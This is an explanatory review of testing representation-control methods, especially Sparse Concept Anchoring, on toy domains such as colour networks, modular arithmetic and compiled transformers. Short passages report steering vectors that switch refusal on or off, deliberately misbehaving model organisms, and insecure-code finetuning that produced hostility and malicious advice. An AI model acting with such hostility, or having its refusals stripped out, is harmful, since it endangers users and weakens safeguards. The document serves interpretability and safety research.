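# Toy domains as testbeds for controlling neural network representations before language models

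## What representation control is, and why it is tested on small problems first

Representation control techniques change what a neural network does by working on the numbers inside it. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Each layer's list is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Some techniques change these lists in a trained network, and others shape them during training. A developer might use either kind to stop a language model from flattering users, or to remove its ability to explain a dangerous procedure, without relying on the wording of a prompt. *REVEAL* (2026), a study of AI agents' traces, credits the term to a 2023 framework by Andy Zou and colleagues, who paired "representation reading" (finding out what the numbers encode) with "representation control" (intervening on them).

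Techniques for controlling neural network representations are usually aimed at language models, but some are first tested on networks that handle only colours. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained small networks to reproduce colours, chose beforehand where the networks would represent "red", and then removed it. The relevance to language models takes a little geometry to explain.

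### Representations as points in a space

A list of three numbers specifies a point in ordinary space, and a longer list does the same in a space with more dimensions. The space of all possible representations at a given layer is called that layer's latent space. Much work on representation control assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the further a representation lies along that direction, the more of the concept is present.

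Suppose a made-up network has a middle layer that holds three numbers, and the direction for red is v = (1, 0, 0). An orange input has the representation a = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a blue input has b = (0, 0, 1). Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. All three vectors here have length 1, so the division changes nothing. The cosine similarity of orange and red is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 0.8, which is fairly close to 1, the value for identical directions. For blue and red it is 0, the value for vectors at a right angle.

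The same arithmetic can be used to change the representations. Suppression subtracts from each representation the part that points along v, which turns orange into (0, 0.6, 0) and leaves blue unchanged. Suppression is a form of steering, which means changing representations while the network runs without changing its weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that turn one layer's list into the next). Weight ablation permanently sets to zero the weights that write and read the first number, so the network can no longer use that number for any input.

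Some concepts in real networks correspond to directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite successful steering along single directions as support, but also list counterexamples in which a concept takes a curved shape or spreads over several interacting subspaces. They treat the idea that concepts are directions as an approximation that holds in some settings.

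An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. One half, the encoder, turns the input into a latent representation, and the other half, the decoder, rebuilds the input from that representation alone. In Fraser and Wielopolski's colour networks, the latent representation has only four or five numbers.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, has no such narrow point. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers at each token position, the residual stream. Every layer adds to that list in two steps: attention brings in information from other positions, and then a small network processes each position separately. In symbols, leaving out some rescaling,

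state after the layer = state before + attention output + small network's output.

The state at any depth is therefore the starting list for the token plus everything earlier layers have added. A concept can enter at many layers and positions, and later layers can read it from any of them.

### Searching for a concept, or choosing its place

Most representation control begins with a search through a trained network. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents a film review as favourable. The researcher collects the model's representations of many reviews, labels each review as favourable or not, and trains a simple model, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart using only the representations. Fraser and Wielopolski mention one method of this type that needs as few as 30 examples per concept.

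Steering vectors come from a similar comparison. To find a direction for refusal, researchers average the representations of prompts that a model refuses and subtract the average for matched prompts that it answers. Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing it makes the model more likely to comply. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) places such methods under "activation engineering", which it treats as a synonym for representation engineering.

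A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's representations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for any one input. The researcher does not choose a concept beforehand, but works out what a direction might stand for by looking at which inputs activate it. Researchers at Anthropic extracted millions of such directions from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sparse autoencoders, which find parts of the network for the researcher to interpret, from probes, which start with a concept and look for the parts that match it.

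The alternative is to choose before training where the network will represent a concept, so that nobody has to look for it afterwards. Sparse Concept Anchoring, Fraser and Wielopolski's method, fixes a direction, called the anchor, and adds a penalty during training that pulls a few labelled examples of red towards it. In their colour networks, labels on fewer than 0.1% of the training examples were enough.

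Researchers have also placed concepts during training in a much larger network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The team labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts and gave each concept its own direction in a layer just before the model's output. The model's average benchmark score came within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used two to sixteen times the computing power. This required far more labelling than a handful of reds, and part of each prediction still does not go through the labelled concepts, although that part shrinks as the models grow.

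Madsen and colleagues make a sharper criticism of searching. A probe shows that information can be read from a representation, but this isn't evidence that the network uses it. A direction from a sparse autoencoder can help rebuild a representation even if the original computation doesn't use that direction. Both points are right, but they apply mainly before anyone intervenes. Barez and colleagues point out that if pushing along a direction reliably changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence of a causal role. A successful push still doesn't show how much of the concept the direction contains.

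### The list nobody has

In the bridge example, a researcher finds a direction for the bridge and suppresses it, and the model stops mentioning the bridge. In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* (2026), Fraser asks how anyone would know that the search had found every such direction. Training shapes a network's latent space to suit its task, not to make it easy to interpret, and Fraser describes two ways this interferes with an intervention.

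A concept may be fragmented, with different representations in different contexts. In the three-number example, suppressing red turned orange into (0, 0.6, 0). If the second number also carried some of the redness, a later layer could still pick it up. A concept may also be entangled with others. If an unrelated concept had the representation (0.6, 0, 0.8), suppressing red would reduce it to (0, 0, 0.8), and the network would unintentionally lose part of that concept.

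Both problems are easy to see with three numbers but not in a language model, because nobody has a full list of the places where the model stores a concept. Refusal is the standard example. A single direction can switch it on and off, but Barez and colleagues warn that this does not make the direction the only representation of refusal, or a complete one, since transformers often store the same information redundantly in several components. They advise researchers to state what share of a network they have examined. They illustrate this with a team that finds no circuit for deception after covering 30% of the computation, though the reader has to assume that someone could measure that share.

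Watching the model's output is only partly useful, because a model that avoids the bridge on a thousand prompts may still mention it on the next one, and checking for side effects means guessing which unrelated abilities to test. Fraser's funding proposal *Concept control in transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring* (2026) calls this a completeness problem that no search after training can rule out, which seems correct. But placing a concept does not necessarily rule it out either, because pulling red towards one direction does not stop a network from keeping a second copy of red somewhere else. Fraser's open questions for transformers include whether information can get around the anchor through the residual stream or attention. Checking for this requires a case in which the right answer is known.

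### What a toy domain is good for

A toy domain is a small artificial task in which the experimenter knows exactly what the concepts are and how they relate. Colour is one example. Every input is a triple of red, green and blue values, with pure red at (1, 0, 0) and orange at roughly (1, 0.5, 0), so the experimenter can calculate how similar two colours are without relying on human judgement. The set of possible inputs is also small enough that one can run a fine grid of colours through the network before and after an intervention and see how it affected each of them, which is not possible with a language model's inputs.

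Such a task can show whether a method can work at all, and one clear success is enough for that. Failures are also easier to interpret, which is Fraser's main reason for staying with colour for the first transformer experiments. If anchoring failed in a language model, the cause might be the method or any of the many other things that go wrong when people train language models. A colour task removes most of those other explanations, but not all of them, because a method could fail in a space of four numbers for lack of room that a larger network would have.

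Small problems also let experimenters check their results against a known answer. The geometry of suppression implies that orange should be damaged less than red and that blue should not be damaged at all, and the experimenter can write down the expected damage for every colour before running anything. Small networks also take little compute to retrain, so an experiment can be repeated many times, which few people could afford with a large language model. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each experiment, each from a different random start, so their results show how often the method works as well as how well it works at its best.

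Most readers want to know how the method will behave in a language model. Showing that it can work in a colour network, or measuring its effects there precisely, is not enough to predict this. The prediction also requires reason to think that language models share whatever property made the method succeed on colour. Fraser's first report of results, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* (2025), explicitly assumes that the core mechanisms of representation stay similar across domains of very different complexity. It also acknowledges that colour has a built-in geometry that may make it unusually well suited to anchoring.

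There is some evidence that this kind of assumption can fail even between much more similar systems. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) studied model organisms, which are language models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can test whether interpretability tools detect it. How easily the tools succeeded depended strongly on the training objective, the behaviour, the architecture and how the training data was generated. Models with the behaviour mixed into more realistic training were often harder to interpret than models that acquired it in a separate step at the end. A colour network resembles a language model much less than these model organisms resemble other language models, so a prediction from it needs more support. That support should include direct checks that language models have the relevant property and a record of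 how earlier methods fared when researchers moved them from toy networks to language models.

### The plan to get from red to language

The colour project began in 2025 with Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher in Melbourne who was moving into AI safety from software consultancy. Part of the motivation was a finding that language models fine-tuned only to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to programming. Fraser took this as a sign that related bad behaviours sit close together in latent space. If so, an anchor set early in training might draw a cluster of related concepts to a known place and keep harmless concepts from mixing with them.

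Fraser's first funding proposal, *Concept anchored representation engineering for alignment* (2025), laid out four steps. The first, arranging the latent space of a colour autoencoder, was already complete after six weeks. The second was to suppress and delete a colour in that autoencoder (four to five weeks), the third was to apply the technique to small transformers (eight to ten weeks), and the fourth was to anchor abstract concepts such as deception in a language model (six to nine weeks). The project page, *DevInterp experiments with color embeddings*, suggested colour mixing as the task for the transformer, so that the architecture and the subject would not change at the same time. Jesse Hoogland, who heads the research organisation Timaeus and recommended the project to a funder, thought the time set aside for language models was probably much too short.

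Fraser has since merged the plan's two autoencoder steps into one, which is now finished, and Fraser and Wielopolski's paper on them appeared in the 2026 proceedings of a workshop on geometry in machine learning. The current step is the colour-mixing transformer. The plan now has two language-model steps instead of one. The first is to train a small model from scratch, starting with concepts such as sentiment and formality. The second uses an existing open model, and the leading candidate for a safety-relevant target there is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In the latest progress update on the 2026 proposal, Fraser reported anchoring red in the colour-mixing transformer with almost no change in its accuracy, but had not yet tried to remove red.

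## Choosing the domain: what colour offers and what the alternatives offer

Colour is one of several small problems that researchers use for this kind of test. Other researchers add up random vectors, train transformers on clock arithmetic or records of board games, or convert a program directly into a transformer's weights. In each case the experimenter has exact knowledge that nobody has of a language model. Experimenters who use colour or arithmetic know the task exactly, and those who convert a program also know how the network works inside, which changes the questions they can answer with an experiment.

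### Two descriptions of colour

A screen mixes red, green and blue light to make each colour. RGB gives the amount of each light, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and these three amounts are the colour's coordinates in a cube. Black is at one corner, (0, 0, 0), white is at the opposite corner, (1, 1, 1), and the greys lie on the line between them. Pure red, green and blue are at the corners next to black, while yellow (1, 1, 0), cyan (0, 1, 1) and magenta (1, 0, 1) are at the corners next to white.

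The HSV description covers the same colours with three different numbers: hue, saturation and value. Value is the largest of the three RGB amounts. Saturation is the gap between the largest and the smallest, divided by the largest, so it is 0 for any grey. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120° and so on round to red again. Between red and yellow, the formula for hue is

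hue = 60° × (green − blue) / (red − blue).

Orange, at (1, 0.5, 0) in RGB, has a hue of 30°, saturation 1 and value 1. Dark red, at (0.5, 0, 0), has a hue of 0°, saturation 1 and value 0.5. Each differs from pure red by 0.5 in a single RGB number, but in HSV orange differs only in hue and dark red only in value.

To predict the damage from removing red, Fraser and Wielopolski needed one number for how similar each colour is to it, and they built that number from HSV:

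similarity = hue similarity × (1 − difference in saturation) × (1 − difference in value).

Hue similarity falls linearly from 1 for identical hues to 0 for hues 90° apart, with an adjustment so that hue counts for less in dull or dark colours. Orange is 30° from red, so its hue similarity is (90 − 30) / 90 = 0.67, and the other two factors are 1. Dark red has the same hue as red, but its lower value halves its score.

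| Colour | RGB | Hue, saturation, value | Distance from red in the RGB cube | Similarity to red (HSV formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | (1, 0.5, 0) | 30°, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Dark red | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0°, 1, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mid-grey | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | none, 0, 0.5 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Yellow | (1, 1, 0) | 60°, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Cyan | (0, 1, 1) | 180°, 1, 1 | 1.73 | 0 |

The last two columns order grey and yellow differently. Grey is nearer to red than yellow is in the RGB cube, but the HSV formula gives grey a similarity to red of 0 and yellow a similarity of one third. RGB distance and the formula's 90° cut-off are both conventions, so neither order is a fact about colour. With a 60° cut-off, yellow would also score 0. Fraser and Wielopolski call their measure heuristic and make no claim about how people perceive colour.

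This does not harm training, because the network learns only to reproduce RGB values, but it affects how to read the results. The colours are exact, but a selectivity score measures how well the damage follows one particular formula. A low score could come from an imprecise intervention or from a formula that does not match how the network arranged its colours.

### What each property is good for

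The first reason for choosing colour in *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* is ground truth, since every colour has RGB values that anyone can check. The network also outputs a colour, so the experimenter can measure its error by subtracting the output from the correct values.

Colours have intermediate cases in a known order, so an experimenter who intervenes on red can tell the expected damage to orange from a side effect. If the concepts were cats and lorries, with no cases in between, an intervention on cats could only succeed or fail.

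Redness varies by degree, so a network can represent it with a single direction. Hue is circular (350° and 10° are only 20° apart), so a network needs at least two dimensions to represent it without a break. Fraser and Wielopolski compare hue to the days of the week, which also form a cycle. Because colour has both kinds of property, researchers can use one small network to test an anchor for a line and an anchor for a plane.

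*Selective regularization* also favours colour because primary colours combine into secondary ones, and suggests that abstract concepts may form similar hierarchies. This argument is weaker, because colour lacks the categories inside categories that are common in language. Yellow contains red and green light, but it is not a kind of red in the way that a spaniel is a kind of dog.

Fraser and Wielopolski divided each side of the cube into eight levels, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 colours, few enough to check every one. They drew about 96,000 training samples from these, so each colour appeared nearly 190 times on average.

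Results in the colour domain are easy to see. Fraser and Wielopolski plot the latent representation of each colour as a dot of that colour. In an early run, the dots began in one clump, opened into something like the RGB cube, and then rounded into a sphere. A misplaced green stands out even if nobody wrote a test for it. The researchers adjusted their training schedule by watching these plots. This is convenient with four dimensions, but it may also be a hidden drawback, since nobody can watch a residual stream with thousands of dimensions in the same way.

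*Cheap repeats.* The smaller of their networks has 263 weights and biases and trains for 1,500 steps, so sixty repeats cost very little.

### Synthetic feature vectors

The simplest alternative to colour is synthetic data with no task. The experimenter picks random directions, calls each one a feature, and adds a few together to make each artificial representation. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 100 directions in 50 dimensions, with exactly five active in each sample. At most 50 directions can be at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions, so these overlap. Representing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition, and many researchers think language models rely on it. In the synthetic data, the experimenter knows which five features went into each sample, and how strongly.

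*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scaled this up to 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Its features also have the family structure that colour lacks. A feature for "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" are never active together. The experimenter can change the overlap, the correlations between features or the depth of the family trees, one at a time.

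Researchers have so far used synthetic models mainly to check sparse autoencoders. Nobody can tell whether the directions a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model are the right ones, so researchers rely on indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used SynthSAEBench to test whether such scores follow true quality, which researchers can compute only on a synthetic model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that even the best sparse autoencoder reached an F1 of only about 0.88, where F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms and a perfect detector scores 1. Probes trained with the right labels reached 0.97 on the more common features.

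As the features overlapped more, the matching pursuit autoencoder reconstructed the vectors more accurately but got worse at finding the real features. In a language model, where the real features are unknown, researchers could have measured only the reconstruction and would have mistaken this result for an improvement.

The clear limitation for representation control is that suppressing a feature in these vectors changes no behaviour unless the experimenter adds a network that uses them. The features are also straight directions by construction, so the domain cannot help determine whether real concepts are straight directions too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how correlated they are, so nobody knows which settings would be realistic.

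### Modular arithmetic

Modular addition wraps round like a clock, on which nine plus five is two. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping back to 0 at 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, each with one right answer. They trained on 30% of these and tested on all the others. This test is complete in a way that even the colour grid's is not, because modular addition has no inputs between the grid points.

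Nanda and colleagues still had to work out how the network got its answers. They found that it converted each number to an angle and added the angles. In the simplest version, each step is 360° / 113, or about 3.19°. The sum 100 + 20 takes 120 steps, or 382.3°. That is the same angle as 22.3°, or 7 steps, which gives the correct answer modulo 113. The real network used five frequencies at once, each with a different step size. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed those five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

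*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites several studies in which networks trained on modular addition arranged the numbers in a ring, similar to the colour wheel, without any encouragement. Networks trained on colour seem to need more help. In *DevInterp experiments with color embeddings*, a network that compressed each bright colour into two numbers arranged the colours in a wheel only after the experimenters forced its representations to have a fixed length.

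Arithmetic is particularly good for studying how a representation forms. Networks trained on it memorise the training questions early but start answering new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the angles to track the general solution as it developed during this delay. Barez and colleagues consider this the most complete demonstration of such measurements in a controlled setting. Because anchoring acts early in training, it would be useful to track an anchored concept in the same way.

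Modular addition is a poor place to test selective removal because the network places the numbers on several circles, each with a different order of neighbours. With a modulus of 113, 0 and 8 are about 3° apart on the circle that the numbers go round 14 times, but 172° apart on the one they go round 35 times. The answers also have no useful gradation, since 8 is as wrong as 60 when the right answer is 7.

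Researchers can know a task completely and still disagree about how a network performs it, as they have with modular addition. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes the view, from work by Zhong and colleagues in 2023, that transformers solve it with one of two algorithms, called Clock and Pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined networks that Zhong's team had trained and found the two kinds nearly identical inside. Both had a disc-shaped arrangement that nobody had previously reported for Clock. A network trained on colour could also be misinterpreted. An anchor fixes where red should go, but the network learns the rest of its arrangement, and researchers have to work out what that is.

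### Board games

In the usual board-game set-up, a transformer receives the moves so far in a game of Othello or chess, but not the board, and learns to predict the next move. An ordinary program can replay the moves to work out what is on each of the 64 squares, so the experimenter has an exact label for every square and can generate as many positions as they like.

The rules also determine what should follow from an intervention. If the experimenter changes the network's representation so that one Othello disc switches from black to white, they can work out from the rules which moves are now legal and compare these with the network's new predictions. Colour offers no close equivalent, because removing red lets the experimenter predict an amount of damage but not a particular new set of correct answers.

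Games also contain concepts that nobody wrote into the rules. Nanda and colleagues mention earlier work on AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned many human chess concepts between training steps 10,000 and 30,000. Labels for such concepts are less exact than labels for squares.

The experimenter does not know how the network encodes the Othello board, or whether it tracks the whole board. That makes the game a natural test for sparse autoencoders, which should find directions for the contents of particular squares. There are far too many games to test them all, and there is no agreed measure of how similar two positions are. The number of squares that differ is easy to count but can mislead, because changing one disc can change most of the legal moves.

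### Transformers with a known algorithm

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) removes the uncertainty about how a network works inside by compiling short programs into transformer weights, with no training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations on one position become the small networks in each layer, and operations that combine positions become attention.

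The main example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "xacx", a small network first marks each x, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. Attention then averages those marks over the positions up to the current one, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer.

The experimenter can therefore list every place where the model stores the fact that a token is x. Nobody has such a list for a language model. Even this small model stores the fact in two places, the dimension for the marks and the input dimension for the letter itself. Zeroing the first would spoil the answer but leave the information in the second.

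Tracr also gives every variable its own dimensions, which nothing else may use in any layer. Anchoring is meant to achieve this separation for one concept through training. A compiled model has it for every variable by construction, so deleting a variable cleanly from one is weak evidence that a concept could be deleted cleanly from a trained model.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream. The letter-counting model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model was also nearly perfect, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It had learned to encode each item's target position differently, so even this small amount of training meant that the algorithm was no longer fully known.

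In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues used gradient descent to train 86 small transformers, forcing each to follow a known algorithm. Most of the algorithms came from Tracr programs.

Suppose the program adds three numbers by first adding a and b, and then adding c. On the input (1, 2, 3) the intermediate sum is 3, and on (4, 5, 6) it is 9. If the experimenter runs the program on the first input but replaces the 3 with the 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Before training, the experimenter chooses one component of the transformer to hold the intermediate sum. Training runs the transformer on the first input, replaces that component's activations with those from the second input, and penalises any answer other than 12. Gupta and colleagues added a stricter step, which swaps the activations of components that have no part in the program. The answer should then stay at 6. They found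 that without this step, these components also influenced the output.

The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's do, since most of Tracr's are zero. But the known algorithm is exact only for the kind of intervention used in training. Gupta and colleagues found that only the intended components mattered when they replaced activations with their averages, but that others mattered too when they replaced them with zeros. They suggest that the algorithms may not describe the models entirely accurately, or that zeroing may be an unreliable test. Weight ablation works by zeroing, so anyone who tried it on these models would have to find out which explanation is right.

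Each InterpBench model performs one task and has too few features to show superposition. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, trained models in which several known algorithms share a component. They hoped that single neurons would end up serving more than one algorithm, but did not have time to check. They also worried that two spare components could hold the same information and compensate for each other when training disturbed only one, so their method disturbs a random half of the spare components at once. The same problem would arise if a transformer held a second copy of its representation of red.

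### Matching the domain to the question

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, object that toy tasks such as arithmetic and board games do not involve natural language, so it is unclear how far their results carry over. They instead train a small language model on children's stories. The small network in each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight may be active at a time, so its output is always a sum of eight known vectors. Most of the neurons they examined have a recognisable subject, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. When they lowered the activation of a neuron associated with hunger, the model became much less likely to continue a sentence about a hungry boy with "eat".

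This answers part of the objection. The experimenter knows exactly what the units are but must still judge what each one means, and there is no complete list of the neurons related to hunger.

| Testbed | Known exactly | Can be varied | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Every input and correct output | Which colour to anchor, size of the latent space | Many concepts, categories within categories |
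| Synthetic vectors | Every feature and when it is active | Number, overlap, correlation, family structure | Any behaviour to change |
| Modular addition | Every question and answer | Size of the number circle, share of questions used in training | Consistent neighbours, an agreed account of the inside |
| Othello and chess | The board after each move, the legal replies | Positions, edits to single squares | A measure of similarity, complete testing |
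| Tracr | The whole computation | The program | Ordinary training, crowded features |
| InterpBench | The intended algorithm and its location | The algorithm, which components carry it out | More than one task per model |
| Sparse Transformer | The units and the vectors they add | Number of neurons, how many are active | Exact meanings for the units |

Several of these teams defend their testbeds as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that fails on an easy case with a known answer is unlikely to work on a language model. This is mostly sensible, but some of the search methods that did badly on InterpBench may have failed because of the testbed. These methods depend on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their models were unusually small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection. Lindner and colleagues also allow that some methods could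 depend on features of real models that compiled ones lack.

Colour is the best of these choices for the basic question about anchoring, which is whether removing a concept damages other things in proportion to their similarity to it. Colours differ from one another by degrees, and a model trained on them has a behaviour that the removal can damage. Synthetic vectors suit questions about crowding, once there is a component that uses them. Modular addition suits questions about when a representation forms, and a board game suits experiments that change a belief to a specific alternative instead of deleting it.

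Colour is least helpful for checking whether the network has kept a second copy of the concept. This problem hardly arises in the autoencoder, because everything has to pass through four or five numbers, but it does arise in a transformer. A colour-mixing transformer also has no list of storage places like Tracr's. Fraser could instead borrow the swap from InterpBench, running the network on a red input but replacing the part of its representation along the anchor with the same part from a blue input. Any red left in the output must have come from somewhere else.

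## Training a colour network with red at a chosen place

Training reduces a number called the loss, which in an ordinary autoencoder measures only how badly the network reproduces its input. Sparse Concept Anchoring adds penalties to the loss that depend on where the representations lie. Fraser and Wielopolski also vary the strength of these penalties during training, because they found no fixed strengths that worked. They arrived at this method after several others had failed, and those failures explain much of its design.

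### The network and its data

In the smaller of the two networks, the encoder passes a colour's RGB values through a hidden layer of 16 units and reduces them to a vector of four numbers. It then divides the vector by its length, so (3, 0, 4, 0), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0). The decoder mirrors the encoder and turns the result back into a colour.

After the division, every representation has length 1, so they all lie on the surface of a sphere. Fixing the length removes one dimension, which is why latitude and longitude are enough to locate any point on a three-dimensional globe. Four numbers therefore leave three dimensions, the number needed to describe colour. The larger network has five numbers in the middle and two hidden layers of 10 units in each half, with 408 weights and biases in all. Fraser used the extra number to reserve a dimension for red.

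The fixed length also prevents the network from keeping a second copy of pure red in the other three numbers, provided that pure red is exactly at the anchor, (1, 0, 0, 0). Every representation has length 1, so when the first number is 1, the other three must be 0 and cannot store anything about red. This does not apply to orange, which is not exactly at the anchor.

The training data are the 512 colours of the grid, whose red, green and blue values are each a multiple of 1/7 from 0 to 1. At each of 1,500 steps, the program draws a batch of 64 colours at random, allowing repeats, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that batch. The logs record 96,064 samples per run, or 1,501 batches. In *Experiment 2.9.1*, the project's notebook for the larger network, runs averaged about 90 seconds on one processor core. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* acknowledges that this is a lot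 of samples for such a simple network, and that anchoring did require longer training, although it adds little computation to each step.

### What the loss penalises

The full loss is

loss = reconstruction + λ(sep) × separation + sum of λ(c) × penalty for each concept c,

where each λ is a weight that sets how much a penalty counts. Write ẑ for a colour's representation after the division. Reconstruction is the squared distance between the input colour and the output colour. If the network returns (0.9, 0.1, 0) for pure red, it costs 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

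Separation stops the network from crowding all the colours into one patch of the sphere. For a batch of B samples it is

separation = 1 / (B(B − 1)) × sum of (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs i ≠ j.

The product ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ is the cosine similarity, because both vectors have length 1. The exponent of 100 limits the penalty almost entirely to close neighbours. Two colours 5° apart on the sphere contribute 0.68, two colours 10° apart contribute 0.22, and two colours 20° apart contribute 0.002. As written, the formula also gives the full penalty to two exactly opposite colours, since (−1)¹⁰⁰ is 1. The notebooks turn on an option called "shift" for this term, which probably prevents that and would also make the penalty fall off somewhat more slowly.

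The remaining penalties concern particular concepts. The table gives their values at two made-up points, one on red's side of the sphere and one on the opposite side. In the larger network, both points would have a fifth coordinate of 0, which would not change the penalties.

| Penalty | Formula | At (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | At (−0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, v = (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 − ẑ · v | 0.4 | 1.6 |
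| Subspace, dimensions 1 and 2 | Sum of squares of the other dimensions | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Anti-anchor, v = (−1, 0, 0, 0) | Larger of 0 and ẑ · v | 0 | 0.6 |
| Anti-subspace, dimension 1 | Square of dimension 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The anchor penalty applies only to samples with a red label. It is 0 when the sample is on the anchor, 1 at a right angle to it and 2 at the opposite point of the sphere.

The subspace penalty suits circular concepts such as hue. It pulls samples with a "vibrant" label (bright, saturated colours) towards the first two dimensions without fixing their position in that plane. Fraser and Wielopolski used it in their main experiment with the smaller network, mostly because it arranges the hues in a wheel that is easy to read in a plot. When they repeated the experiment without the penalty, red still went to its anchor.

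Both repulsive penalties apply to every sample, so they need no labels. The anti-subspace penalty pushes colours towards 0 in the first dimension from either side, but more weakly as they get closer. The anti-anchor penalty, placed directly opposite red, pushes at full strength until a colour has left the negative side. If red is at one end of an axis in a colour wheel, cyan naturally lands at the other. This doesn't harm suppression, but deleting the whole dimension removes cyan's place as well as red's.

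Fraser and Wielopolski call the smaller network, which has only attractive penalties, the anchored architecture. They call the larger one, which has the anchor and both repulsive penalties, the isolated architecture.

A small penalty can decide where red goes because reconstruction doesn't depend on how the representations are rotated. Rotating all the representations in a trained network together, and the decoder's first set of weights to match, leaves the output exactly the same. An anchor for a single colour therefore only has to select a rotation that puts red in the right place, which doesn't make reconstruction any worse. Reserving a dimension is harder, because no rotation can clear a dimension that the colours already fill. The network has to change the shape of the whole arrangement, which helps to explain why the isolated architecture took more attempts to get right.

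### Rare and noisy labels

Fraser and Wielopolski did not simply label the red samples. They gave each colour a probability of getting the label,

p(red) = 0.08 × [r × (1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸,

and drew at random each time the colour came up. Pure red gets the label 8% of the time. Orange at (1, 0.5, 0) gets it about 0.8% of the time, and dark red at (0.5, 0, 0) about 0.03%. The same colour can therefore have a label in one batch and none in the next. An unlabelled red does not count as "not red". Its anchor penalty is just missing for that sample.

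The expected number of labels follows from the formula. Over the eight levels of red, r⁸ adds up to 1.372. Over the 64 combinations of green and blue, (1 − g/2 − b/2)⁸ adds up to 4.195. The average probability over the grid is therefore

0.08 × 1.372 × 4.195 / 512 = 0.000899, or about 0.09%.

Multiplying this by 96,064 samples gives an expected 86 labels per run, only 15 of them on pure red. Fraser and Wielopolski report 83 ± 8. The same calculation for vibrant labels, using the formula 0.01 × (saturation × value)¹⁰, gives 114, and they report 108 ± 11. Both reported averages are a little low, but by less than the usual difference between runs.

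With so few labels, only about one batch in 18 contains a red label, so the anchor penalty is zero at most steps. The number of labels also varied by chance, from 64 to 104 over 60 runs in *Experiment 2.4.1*, the notebook for the anchored architecture. The networks that Fraser and Wielopolski chose for their main results had 73 labels in the anchored case and 75 in the isolated one. Both counts are below average, so those results did not depend on having unusually many labels.

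The figure of 0.09% makes the supervision look scarcer than it is, because it counts each of a colour's nearly 190 appearances as a separate sample. By the label formula, about 30 of the 512 colours (around 6%) should get a red label at least once in a run. A language model usually sees most of its training passages only a few times, so the number of labels is a better guide than the percentage when planning to label text. That number, 86, is still small, but an abstract concept in a much larger space might need more labels.

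The random labels imitate what a developer might get from an automatic classifier run over web text. *Selective regularization*, the first version of the method, used a similar scheme that labelled pure red half the time, so the later experiments worked with much less labelling. But the noise is mild, because a colour with no red light has a probability of exactly 0. No run ever labels cyan or blue as red, and the doubtful labels go mainly to oranges and pinks, which belong near red anyway. A classifier for deception might instead mark every crime novel as deceptive. This error would pull a whole unrelated subject towards the anchor, and random labels on colours cannot show how much damage that would do.

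### Clearing the dimension before filling it

The anchor and anti-subspace penalties conflict for red, because the anchor pulls red along the first dimension while the anti-subspace penalty pushes every colour out of it. Fraser and Wielopolski deal with this by changing the penalties' weights over time. In the isolated architecture, the repulsive penalties dominate at first and empty the dimension. The anchor dominates from about step 200, and by step 750 the anti-subspace weight is close to zero.

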